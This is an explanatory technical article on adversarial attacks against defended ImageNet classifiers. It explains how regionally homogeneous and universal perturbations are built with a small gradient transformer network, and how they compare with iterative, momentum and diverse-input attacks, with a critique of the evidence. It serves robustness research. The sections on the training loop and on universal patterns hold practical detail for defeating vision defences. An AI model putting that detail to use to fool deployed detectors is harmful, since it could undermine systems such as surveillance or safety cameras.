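# Regionally correlated adversarial perturbations against defended image classifiers and detectors

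## Background: adversarial perturbations, defences and how attacks are scored

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a computer vision model err. Most methods choose the change to each pixel separately, and the result looks like fine coloured static when magnified. In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) proposed perturbations whose pixels change together within columns, blocks or other regions, and argued that these are especially strong against models with defences. Their work builds on attacks and defences published mostly between 2014 and 2018 and tested mostly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

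### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class. Its loss measures how badly it did on one image. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

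The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale of digital images. With ε = 16, a value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limits most of its experiments to budgets of 16 or less, because people see such a perturbation as slight noise if they see it at all. The limit applies to each value separately, regardless of neighbouring pixels, so raising every value by 16 uses the same budget as randomly raising or lowering each one by 16.

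The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, L the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.

For example, suppose an image has three values, (120, 64, 200), with gradient (0.02, −0.05, 0.001) and ε = 16. The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1), so the adversarial image is (136, 48, 216). If the loss were linear in the pixels, it would rise by 16 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.001) = 1.136, and a classifier that had been 90% sure of the correct class would now be about 29% sure. The third value changes as much as the second, although the loss is fifty times less sensitive to it, because the attack uses only the sign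 of the gradient and changes every pixel by the full ε.

An image with three pixels needs large gradients for this to work. Real images have so many pixels that small gradients are enough, which Goodfellow and colleagues explain with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to εmn. The possible shift therefore grows with n even when ε is fixed. A 299 × 299 colour image, the input size for the widely used classifier Inception v3, has 268,203 values.

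### Better attacks from the same gradient

A single step relies on the loss being roughly linear over the whole distance ε, which it often isn't. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps instead, computing a new gradient each time and clipping any value that went outside the budget. They changed each pixel by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 at ε = 16. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure, usually started from a random point inside the budget.

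Iteration makes an attack far stronger on the model that supplies the gradients, and often weaker on any other, because the perturbation fits itself to the quirks of one network. Two remedies became standard. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made each step follow a running total of the gradients so far, each first scaled to a common size, so that one odd gradient cannot throw the search off course. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resized the image and padded it with zeros before taking the gradient, with probability 0.5 at each step. Their own comparison, at ε = 15, has all the variants side by side. The attacker computes every perturbation on Inception v3 and then tries it on Inception v3 itself and on Inception v4:

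| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 64.6% | 23.5% |
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| Iterative with diverse inputs | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| Iterative with both | 99.9% | 63.9% |

Li and colleagues call the attacks in the last two rows MIM and DIM. DIM is the strongest baseline in most of their comparisons.

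Diverse inputs do not always help. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked four ImageNet classifiers with perturbations computed on a fifth model. Diverse inputs raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the fifth model was naturally trained (on ordinary images only), but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when that model was adversarially trained. Li and colleagues computed their perturbations on naturally trained models, so DIM is a reasonable baseline for their attack. It would be a poor one for attacks computed on a defended model.

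### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under attack, called the target, including its weights, gradients and any defence it uses. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target and computes the perturbation on another model, called the source, hoping that both will make the same mistake. Transfer attacks are one kind of black-box attack. In other black-box attacks, the attacker sends the target many queries and learns from its outputs.

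A grey-box attack is intermediate between a white-box and a black-box attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a classifier and uses it against the same classifier with a cleaning step placed in front. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses this setting, with an attacker who knows the classifier's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defence.

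Authors use "white-box" and "grey-box" loosely. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, report "white-box" tests in which the attacker never sees their denoiser, though they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name. These tests are grey-box, which is a large difference because an attacker who knew about the denoiser could also compute gradients through it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, use "gray-box" much more broadly, for any attacker with partial knowledge.

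Attacks also differ in how many images one perturbation serves. The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, trace the idea to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who built such patterns by iterating over a small sample of images. A universal pattern is generally weaker than one computed for a specific image, but once it exists, the attacker can use it without a gradient and without seeing the image in advance.

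### How the defences work

Some defences leave the classifier as it is and clean the image first. Guo and colleagues tested several such transformations, among them total variance minimisation. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for static and low for smooth areas. The defence keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for a new image z that minimises

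(mismatch between z and the input on the kept pixels) + λ · (total variation of z)

with λ = 0.03 in their experiments. Suppose three neighbouring pixels of value 100 become 116, 84 and 116 under attack. Their total variation goes from 0 to 64, and the minimisation has every reason to flatten them again, whereas a uniform shift to 116 adds no variation within the group.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used random resizing and padding as a defence. They enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side and then placed it at a random position on a 331 × 331 canvas of zeros. There are 12,528 possible outcomes, and the attacker cannot know which one will come up. The reasoning is that iterative perturbations depend on exact pixel positions and lose their effect when the grid shifts. Their entry in the 2017 NIPS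 competition on adversarial defences put the random layers in front of an adversarially trained model and came second of 107 teams. A few months after the paper, an overlapping group of researchers used the same operation in the diverse-input attack.

Liao and colleagues' high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a network that learns to subtract the perturbation, won that competition. Training a denoiser to match the clean image pixel by pixel had worked badly. On images with ε = 4 perturbations computed on the classifier itself, one such denoiser got more than twice as close to the clean pixels as another, yet the classifier was right on only 20.0% of its output, against 51.4% for the other. The small errors left after denoising grow as they pass through the classifier's layers, an effect the paper calls error amplification. HGD is therefore trained to minimise the difference between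 the classifier's high-level outputs for the clean and denoised images, rather than the difference between their pixels. Its 210,000 adversarial training images all came from single-step or iterative gradient sign attacks on naturally trained models, so they included no differently structured perturbations.

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. In the formulation that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, take from Madry and colleagues, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

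average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The objective is to find the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Nobody can solve the first step, the inner maximisation, exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it, and what the model learns depends on which attack is used.

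Adversarial training with a single-step attack can fail because the model can reach a low loss by becoming hard to attack in one step. Its loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the gradient does not give the attack a useful direction, a problem called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on an Inception v3 trained with single-step attacks. The model's error rate was 26.6% under a single-step attack computed on the model itself and 36.3% under the same attack computed on an unprotected Inception v4. An attack with full access to a model should be at least as effective as a transferred one, unless the model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

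Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial images made using other, already trained models to the training data. The model being trained cannot weaken these images because it has no influence on them. The paper proves a bound on the error under a future transfer attack, provided that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training, which is hard to check in advance.

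PGD adversarial training runs several PGD iterations against the model's current weights at every training step. Masking the gradient at one point is no longer enough to stop the attack, because each iteration recomputes the gradient at a new point. This requires more computation, since each weight update needs many passes through the network. Adversarial training with feature denoising adds blocks that smooth the network's intermediate feature maps, for instance by replacing each position with a weighted average of similar positions, and trains the whole network against PGD attacks. Li and colleagues tested a model of this kind that had won a 2018 defence competition.

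### Detectors, segmentation models and mAP

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class label and usually a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns every pixel a class label, such as road, sky or dog.

A detector's predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a set of photographs contains ten dogs and the detector draws eight dog boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision, so average precision averages precision over the range of recall values. Mean average precision,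 or mAP, commonly averages that figure over all classes, and an attacker tries to lower it.

Li and colleagues describe their mAP as the average of the precisions at different recall values. Nguyen and colleagues also average over several overlap thresholds, and warn that definitions differ between papers. A fall in mAP within one experiment is still informative, but comparing absolute figures from two papers requires checking both definitions.

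### Success rate and increase in error

The problem is similar for classifiers. Li and colleagues report the increase in error rate, which is the error rate on attacked images minus the error rate on clean ones. One of their targets, an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, misclassifies 21.3% of clean test images and 45.9% under their attack at ε = 16, an increase of 24.6 percentage points.

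The same result could be reported as either of two attack success rates, both larger. Jiang and Chen count every misclassified image in their main results, which would give 45.9% but include images that the model misclassified even without the attack. Both papers by Xie and colleagues test only on images that all their models classify correctly. On that basis, the rate would be about 31% of the images that the model had right before the attack (78.7% of the total), assuming that the attack did not accidentally correct any of the others. Guo and colleagues count any change in the prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another.

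The choice of images affects the reported results. When Jiang and Chen measured how much diverse inputs hurt an adversarially trained source, the drop on one target, ConvNeXt-B, was 16.2 points over all images and 19.0 over the images that the target classified correctly. The increase in error is also limited by the target's clean error. Among the nine defences that Li and colleagues attacked, clean error ranges from 18.6% for HGD to 48.6% for a model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. An attack could therefore add at most 51.4 points to the error of the logit-pairing model.

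## What it means for the pixels of a region to move together

Li and colleagues began by running white-box attacks on a naturally trained ResNet-152 and on an adversarially trained model, and plotting the two perturbations one above the other. They describe the perturbation from the attack on the adversarially trained model as coarser, more locally correlated and more structured. In the first version of their paper, they mention an earlier observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of adversarially trained models line up well with what people see in an image.

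They found the same contrast in three other settings. In the first, the defended model had adversarial training with feature denoising. The second compares models on universal perturbations, and its defended model was trained with the method from *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018), which adds a single perturbation to every image and keeps updating it as the network trains. In the third, the models segment the pancreas in 82 abdominal CT scans from the US National Institutes of Health. A network of this kind takes cubes of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels as input and labels each voxel, as *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) describes, so the coarser look is not limited to classifiers of colour photographs.

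All of this evidence is visual. Li and colleagues show examples but don't measure the difference, and others have described similar pictures differently. Shafahi and colleagues compared universal perturbations for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and wrote that the one for their defended network has *little* geometric structure compared with the one for the naturally trained network. The two groups may well have seen the same thing. For Shafahi and colleagues, "structure" seems to mean regular texture, such as the checkerboards they report for another naturally trained network. For Li and colleagues, it seems to mean that neighbouring pixels agree. A one-pixel checkerboard has a very regular texture even though every pixel differs from the ones beside it.

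The size of a perturbation also affects how it looks. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) reports that universal perturbations against hardened models become clearly visible and, in segmentation, show patterns of the scene that the attacker wants the model to predict. But the paper searched for the smallest universal perturbation that makes a model wrong on 75% of images, which on a 200-class subset of ImageNet was ε = 8.4 for the undefended model and 25.6 for one of the hardened models. Some of the change in appearance may come from this threefold increase in size.

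### Measurements that come close

Several groups have measured a related property, mostly with a Fourier or cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the image, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, computed PGD perturbations for every image in a test set and averaged the spectra of those that fooled the model. The perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies for the naturally trained model, but were biased towards low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as natural images are. Yin and colleagues warn that these statistics depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation, so they apply to PGD on these models and not to adversarial perturbations in general. *A Spectral Perspective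 towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same low-frequency bias in robust models.

The contrast depends on the dataset, though. According to *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the attack gradients of naturally trained models are concentrated at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 images), and adversarial training shifts them to lower frequencies. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the gradients of naturally trained models are already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrates them further. Li and colleagues attack ImageNet classifiers, so the difference they saw is probably one of degree.

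Nearby pixels are correlated even in the static-like perturbations of an undefended model. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) gives the covariance between pixels in the perturbations of a classifier with ordinary training. The correlation falls off over a short distance, much faster than it does in the images themselves.

The measurements therefore support the direction of the effect Li and colleagues saw. They don't show whether the pixels of a particular column or block move together, because neither a spectrum nor a covariance curve is broken down by region.

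### Regions, and a score for them

A region partition puts every pixel of the image into exactly one of K regions. Li and colleagues write it as a function r(h, w) that takes a pixel's row h and column w and returns the number of its region. Their default is

r(h, w) = w

which makes every column, one pixel wide, a region of its own. Setting r(h, w) = h gives rows. For a 6 × 6 image they also give

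r(h, w) = ⌊h/3⌋ + 2⌊w/3⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Counting rows and columns from 0, the pixel in row 4 and column 1 goes to region 1 + 0 = 1, and the whole image falls into four 3 × 3 blocks. Their remaining partition consists of slanted bands with a slope of 0.5.

In the strict case, all pixels in a region change by the same amount within each colour channel. This leaves the attacker far fewer choices. An attacker who changes every value by either +ε or −ε chooses 268,203 signs on a 299 × 299 colour image, but only 897 if each column must have one sign per channel. In the looser case, the values within a region are strongly correlated but not equal. Li and colleagues set no threshold for "strongly".

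There was no standard measure of how far the pixels of a region move together. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) knew of no established measure even of the smoothness of adversarial perturbations. They proposed three, none of which takes a partition of the image into regions as input. Two of them smooth the perturbation, one with a Gaussian blur and the other with a low-pass filter, and measure how much it changes. The third predicts each pixel from the values and slopes around it and measures the error.

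For regions, something simpler will do, namely the share of the perturbation's variance that lies between regions:

H = Σₖ nₖ (mₖ − m)² / Σᵢ (δᵢ − m)²

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel i in one colour channel, m is the mean change over the whole image, nₖ is the number of pixels in region k, and mₖ is the mean change in that region. Statisticians call this ratio eta squared. It is 1 when the perturbation is constant within each region and 0 when all regions have the same mean. H is undefined for a uniform shift of the whole image, because the shift has no variance, but it can count as 1 since the shift is constant within every region.

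Take a 4 × 4 image with ε = 16 in which every row of the perturbation is (+16, −16, −16, +16). Each column is constant, so H = 1 by column. Now flip two of the sixteen values, the first in row 1 and the second in row 3:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −16 | −16 | −16 | +16 |
| Row 2 | +16 | −16 | −16 | +16 |
| Row 3 | +16 | +16 | −16 | +16 |
| Row 4 | +16 | −16 | −16 | +16 |
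| Column mean | +8 | −8 | −16 | +16 |

The overall mean is still 0. The top of the fraction is 4 × (64 + 64 + 256 + 256) = 2,560 and the bottom is 16 × 256 = 4,096, so H = 0.625.

The same sixteen numbers score only 0.125 whether the regions are rows or 2 × 2 blocks. Calling a perturbation "regionally homogeneous" is therefore not very informative without specifying the regions. For example, a ramp with the values (−12, −4, +4, +12) in every row scores 1 by column, 0 by row and 0.8 by block.

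Scores should be compared with a baseline, because random noise scores above 0 on average. If N pixels take their values in random order, H averages (K − 1)/(N − 1), which is 3/15 = 0.2 in the 4 × 4 example, so the two scores of 0.125 are slightly below chance. For the 299 columns of a 299 × 299 image, the baseline is 1/300, so even a modest score would be evidence that the pixels in a column move together. If every pixel is its own region, every perturbation scores 1, so the score can't distinguish between perturbations.

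The score H also covers regions whose pixels only partly move together. When regions are large, H is close to the correlation between two pixels picked from the same region. For example, suppose a perturbation shifts each column of a large image by either +16 or −16, chosen at random. Flipping the sign of one value in ten at random lowers H by column from 1 to about 0.64.

### The hard case: random columns

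Noise made of columns with random signs is hard to classify under a loose definition of "smooth" or "coarse". Each column is one pixel wide and is set to +16 or −16 with equal probability. A pixel has the same value as every other pixel in its column, but its value doesn't help predict that of the pixel immediately to its right. Total variation is on average half that of noise with an independent random sign at each pixel, and all of it comes from differences between horizontal neighbors.

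Li and colleagues attacked an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training by giving each region a random sign, without using gradients or training. This raised the model's error by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 24.6 for their trained perturbation with the same partition.

A perturbation that moves the pixels of a region together may also be low-frequency noise, which Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) define in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They apply the discrete cosine transform to each colour channel, keep only the n × n terms with the lowest frequencies, set the others to zero and transform back. With n = 128 and a 299 × 299 image, this keeps 16,384 of the 89,401 terms, or 18.3%.

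Leaving out constant factors, the term with vertical frequency i and horizontal frequency j is

v(i, j) = Σₕ Σ_w δ(h, w) · cos(πi(2h + 1)/2d) · cos(πj(2w + 1)/2d)

with d = 299 and all indices counted from 0. If δ depends only on the column, the sum over h involves nothing but the first cosine, and that sum is zero for every i except i = 0. At most 299 terms are left, one for each horizontal frequency. Because the signs are random, the energy (the sum of squares) spreads evenly over those 299 terms on average. The filter keeps the lowest 128 of them and so keeps 128/299 of the energy, about 43%. The typical size of the change, as a root mean square, drops from 16 to about 10.5. Independent static keeps 18% of its energy and drops to about 6.9.

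The next table compares random columns with three other perturbations of a 299 × 299 image, all of which change every value by exactly 16. The blocks are 13 × 13 pixels, so the image divides evenly into 529 of them. The figures for perturbations with random signs are averages.

| Perturbation | H by column | H by block | Energy kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent static | 0.003 | 0.006 | 18% |
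| Random columns | 1 | 0.07 | 43% |
| Alternating columns (+16, −16, +16, ...) | 1 | 0.006 | 0.2% |
| Random blocks | 0.04 | 1 | 94% |

Alternating columns have the highest possible homogeneity by column, yet the filter removes almost all of their energy. Random blocks keep nearly all their energy but score barely above chance by column. A wave that varies only from top to bottom scores 0 by column, however slowly it varies. Low frequency and regional homogeneity overlap when the regions are compact and fairly large, since a slowly varying perturbation hardly changes within such a region. With thin regions, a perturbation can have either property without the other.

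The table also shows a gap in the argument from the pictures. The local correlation that Li and colleagues noticed describes the random blocks better than the random columns, because a column ties together pixels at opposite edges of the image and leaves immediate neighbours untied. The pictures are therefore a reason to use correlated noise of some kind, but not columns in particular, which have to be justified by how well the attack works. The network that Li and colleagues use to generate their perturbations accepts any partition, so they could at least test the choice.

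### Universal, sparse and patch perturbations

A universal perturbation works across many images, but it need not be homogeneous, because its pixels can change in different directions. Shafahi and colleagues built universal perturbations for one naturally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with four optimisers. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced a noisy pattern that cut accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%. Optimisers that normalise the gradient produced checkerboards and other geometric shapes, which cut accuracy to about 13%. A one-pixel checkerboard on a 32 × 32 image would score exactly 0 for homogeneity by column, because each column holds as many positive changes as negative ones.

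An attacker could also compute new column values for each image, which would make the perturbation homogeneous but not universal. The two properties tend to occur together in the work of Li and colleagues because their training leads the network to produce nearly the same columns for every image, which the definition does not require.

Sparse perturbations change few pixels, and in the extreme case only one. The usual measure of sparsity is the number of values that change, but Duhme and colleagues prefer measures that also account for the sizes of the changes. One of these, the Hoyer measure, is 0 when all changes are equally large and 1 when only one value changes. Sparsity measures don't separate random columns from independent static, because both change every value by 16. Both get a Hoyer score of 0, but random columns score 1 by column and independent static scores 0.003.

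Group-sparse attacks are more closely related to regionally correlated perturbations. They concentrate the change in a few groups of pixels and leave most of the image as it was. They use regions only to decide where the change goes, so the pixels within a chosen group can still take different values.

Duhme and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes sparse attacks harder. They computed attacks under a range of norms, including ones close to ℓ1, which limits the total size of the changes and is usually associated with sparse solutions. Against adversarially trained models, even those attacks had to alter almost the whole image. This fits the idea that defended models are easier to attack with dense perturbations than with sparse ones, but it doesn't show that the pixels in a dense perturbation should move together. The smoothness results don't show this either, because Duhme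 and colleagues rescaled each curve separately for every model, which removed the difference in level between defended and undefended models.

An adversarial patch also differs in having no budget limiting how much each pixel can change. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) attacks object detectors by pasting a small square into the picture, by default 40 × 40 pixels in the top left corner. The attacker limits the patch's area but uses whatever pixel values work best, so anyone can see it. On a 299 × 299 image the patch would cover 1.8% of the pixels, whereas a perturbation made of columns at ε = 16 covers all of them and changes none by more than 16. The pixels within a patch can also differ from one another as much as the attacker likes, so a patch that defeats a detector is no evidence that column or block noise would.

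## The gradient transformer module and its single pattern for all images

The gradient of a naturally trained classifier looks like static, so an attacker who wants columns or blocks has to impose them. Li and colleagues do this with a very small network, the gradient transformer module. It takes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels and returns another array of the same size, T(g). The rest of the attack is the fast gradient sign method:

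x_adv = x + ε · sign(T(g))

The attacker trains T once, using the gradients of a naturally trained source model (Inception v3 by default), and needs no defended model.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the source model's loss on a clean image.
2. Pass g through the module to get the transformed gradient ĝ = T(g).
3. Add ε · sign(ĝ) to the image, run the altered image through the same source model and compute the loss again.
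4. Keep the image and the source model fixed, and adjust the module's parameters so that this loss goes up.

The module learns only from the source model's loss on the altered image, without examples of good perturbations. Li and colleagues trained the module with the Adam optimiser for 50 passes over 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, then tested the attack on 5,000 other images from the same set. They describe the training as very fast, because step 4 adjusts so few parameters.

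The sign function in step 3 is flat everywhere except at zero, so a tiny change in ĝ almost never changes the image, and the gradient that step 4 needs is zero. Training the module therefore requires a substitute for the sign function's slope, such as treating it as 1 when computing gradients. The published equations include the sign function but no such substitute.

The regional structure has to come from the way T is built, because nothing in the four-step loop favours regions. The loop also makes no reference to defences. With a large enough network as T, it could produce pixel-by-pixel noise that fools Inception v3 and little else.

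### Inside the module

The module has two layers and a shortcut:

T(g) = RN(conv(g)) + g

Here conv is a convolution, RN is a new layer that Li and colleagues call region norm, and the "+ g" carries the original gradient past both layers unchanged.

The convolution is 1 × 1, so it mixes the three colour values of one pixel and ignores the pixel's neighbours. Its output in channel c is

W(c, red) · g(red) + W(c, green) · g(green) + W(c, blue) · g(blue) + b(c)

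with the same weights W and biases b at every pixel. Three output channels with three weights each make nine weights, plus three biases, for 12 parameters in all.

Li and colleagues call this layer 1 × 1 when they define the module but "3 × 3" when they count its parameters. Their count fits only a 1 × 1 layer, because a 3 × 3 convolution with three input and three output channels would have 84 parameters (81 weights and three biases). The "3 × 3" presumably refers to the table of weights, which has three input colours by three output colours.

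Region norm works on the convolution's output. It takes all the values x that fall in region k, computes their mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and then applies

x̄ᵢ = (xᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

yᵢ = γₖ x̄ᵢ + βₖ

Each region has its own trainable scale γₖ and shift βₖ. The mean and standard deviation are computed over every pixel in the region, across all three colour channels and all images in the training batch. If the region is one column of 299 pixels, a batch of N images gives 897N values. A small constant under the square root keeps σₖ away from zero. After training, running averages replace the batch mean and standard deviation.

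Batch normalisation, the standard layer of this kind, uses the same two equations but keeps a separate mean, scale and shift for each channel and pools over the whole image. Region norm instead divides the values by position and pools over the channels. Li and colleagues use it to impose the regions, whereas other normalisation layers are meant to make training faster and more stable.

Region norm adds 2K parameters for K regions, so the module has 12 + 2K in total. Li and colleagues' released code resizes every image to 299 × 299, and their default partition makes each column a region, which gives 12 + 2 × 299 = 610 parameters. A universal perturbation whose values can all vary freely has 268,203 parameters.

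### How the pixels of a region come to agree

Normalising a region does not make its values equal, so its pixels all move in the same direction only when the shift β is large enough, relative to the scale γ, to give every output the same sign. Suppose the convolution gives a region the values 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With γ = 1 and β = 0.2, the outputs are −1.14, −0.25, 0.65 and 1.54, and after the sign function half the pixels go down by ε and half go up. With γ = 0.1 and β = 1, the outputs are 0.87, 0.96, 1.04 and 1.13, and all the pixels go up by ε.

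Training starts far from that state. Li and colleagues initialise region norm to output zero, which leaves only the shortcut, so at first T(g) = g and the attack is exactly the fast gradient sign method. They consider this a good starting point because a real loss gradient already fools the source model much better than random noise does. This initialisation also means that the module can be added to any gradient-based attack without changing how the attack initially behaves.

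Because γₖ starts at zero, the first update changes only the scales and shifts. The training signal reaches the convolution through region norm, which multiplies it by γₖ, so none reaches the convolution while γₖ is zero.

The gradient for a shift is the sum of the loss gradients at all the outputs in its region:

∂L/∂βₖ = Σⱼ ∂L/∂yⱼ

βₖ goes up if raising the whole column would on balance increase the loss over the batch, and goes down if lowering the column would. The module has no parameter for a single pixel, so it cannot adjust pixels individually.

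Li and colleagues locate the link between pixels in a different formula, the gradient with respect to the convolution's output at one pixel. With mₖ for the number of values in the region, it is

∂L/∂xᵢ = (1 / mₖσₖ) · [ mₖ ∂L/∂x̄ᵢ − Σⱼ ∂L/∂x̄ⱼ − x̄ᵢ Σⱼ (∂L/∂x̄ⱼ) x̄ⱼ ]

Both sums run over the whole region and have the same value for each of its pixels. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that region norm makes the connections between a region's pixels much denser, but connected pixels don't necessarily move together. The sum of ∂L/∂xᵢ over the region is zero (ignoring the small constant in σₖ), because subtracting Σⱼ ∂L/∂x̄ⱼ removes exactly the part that the pixels have in common. So this gradient can never make the convolution raise or lower a region as a whole. The shifts do this, together with the convolution's biases, which also add the same amount at every pixel.

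### Why every image gets the same pattern

Li and colleagues trained the module on the gradients of individual images, so one would expect a different perturbation for each image. They got nearly the same one every time. The reason is easiest to see after training, when μₖ and σₖ are fixed numbers and the whole module reduces to one line. With sₖ = γₖ/σₖ and tₖ = βₖ − γₖμₖ/σₖ, the output in channel c at pixel i of region k is

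T(g) = [ sₖ · b(c) + tₖ ] + [ sₖ · (Wg)(c, i) + g(c, i) ]

The left bracket, the fixed part, is the same for every image and every pixel of the region. The right bracket, the image part, depends on the gradient at that one pixel.

Li and colleagues checked which part dominates by placing four probes in the module. Probe a measures the convolution's response to the gradient before the bias is added, b measures the bias, c measures the output of region norm, and d measures the gradient on the shortcut. Over 50,000 training iterations, they counted how often |b| was more than ten times |a|, and how often |c| was more than ten times |d|, for modules trained on 4, 5,000 and 45,000 images.

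When the module was trained on 5,000 or 45,000 images, the bias was much larger than the convolution's response to the gradient, and the output of region norm was much larger than the shortcut, so almost nothing of the individual image was left. With 4 training images, the bias was not much larger than the response. Success against six defended models followed the same pattern. Replacing the image's gradient with zeros made a large difference to the 4-image module and a smaller one to the modules trained on more images.

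Li and colleagues attribute the single pattern to under-fitting. A model with very few parameters cannot adapt to thousands of different cases, so it learns one answer that does reasonably well on all of them. Under-fitting is normally a fault, and textbooks advise correcting it with a larger model or less restrictive training. Li and colleagues caused it deliberately by training a module with a few hundred parameters on at least 5,000 images. They never explicitly required the module to produce a universal perturbation, unlike earlier methods that build one by design.

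The experiment supports the under-fitting account, because it varied the number of images and the fixed part took over as that number grew. But the one-line formula shows that the module could hardly have produced regions any other way. To give each image its own columns, it would need a step that combines the gradients down a column, for example by averaging them, and passes the result on. It has no such step, because the convolution processes one pixel at a time and region norm subtracts averages instead of passing them on. The image part therefore varies from pixel to pixel, as the gradient does. Only the fixed part is constant within a region, so in this design a perturbation becomes homogeneous to the extent that it becomes universal. Under-fitting explains why training moves towards the fixed part, but a larger version of region norm that kept the column averages might well produce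 columns that differ from image to image.

To make the pattern fully universal, the attacker feeds the module zeros instead of a gradient and saves the output. Li and colleagues suggest that someone could stick such a pattern on the lens of a surveillance camera, but they did not try this. A film on a lens would blur and tint the picture in ways that adding exactly ±16 to stored pixel values does not.

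When Li and colleagues trained the module on Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2 instead of Inception v3, the gradients, parameters and resulting pattern changed, but the module still produced one perturbation for all images.

### At most six colours

With zeros as input, the image part vanishes and the perturbation is

u = ε · sign(sₖ · b(c) + tₖ)

This formula does not depend on a pixel's position within its region, so under the default partition each column of the perturbation is a single colour, with +ε or −ε in each of red, green and blue. Before clipping to the 0 to 255 range, the share of variance between regions, computed by column, is exactly 1 in each channel.

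Three channels with two signs each allow eight colours, but the module can't produce all of them. Every column has its own sₖ and tₖ, but all columns use the same three biases. Take b = −0.4 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.5 for blue. Here is what three columns would look like:

| s | t | Red | Green | Blue | Change at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | (−16, +16, +16) |
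| −1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | (+16, +16, −16) |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | (+16, +16, +16) |

Each row of the table gives the values of a straight line, s · b + t, at the three biases. Green has the middle bias, so its value always lies between those of red and blue. When red and blue have the same sign, green must share it. No column can therefore raise or lower green alone, which excludes two of the eight combinations and leaves six. If two of the biases are equal, those two channels always move together and only four combinations remain.

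The channel that ends up with the middle bias determines which two colours are missing, so they can vary between training runs. The restriction comes from pooling over the channels. If region norm had a separate scale and shift for each channel, as batch normalisation does, all eight colours would be available, but it would need 6K parameters instead of 2K.

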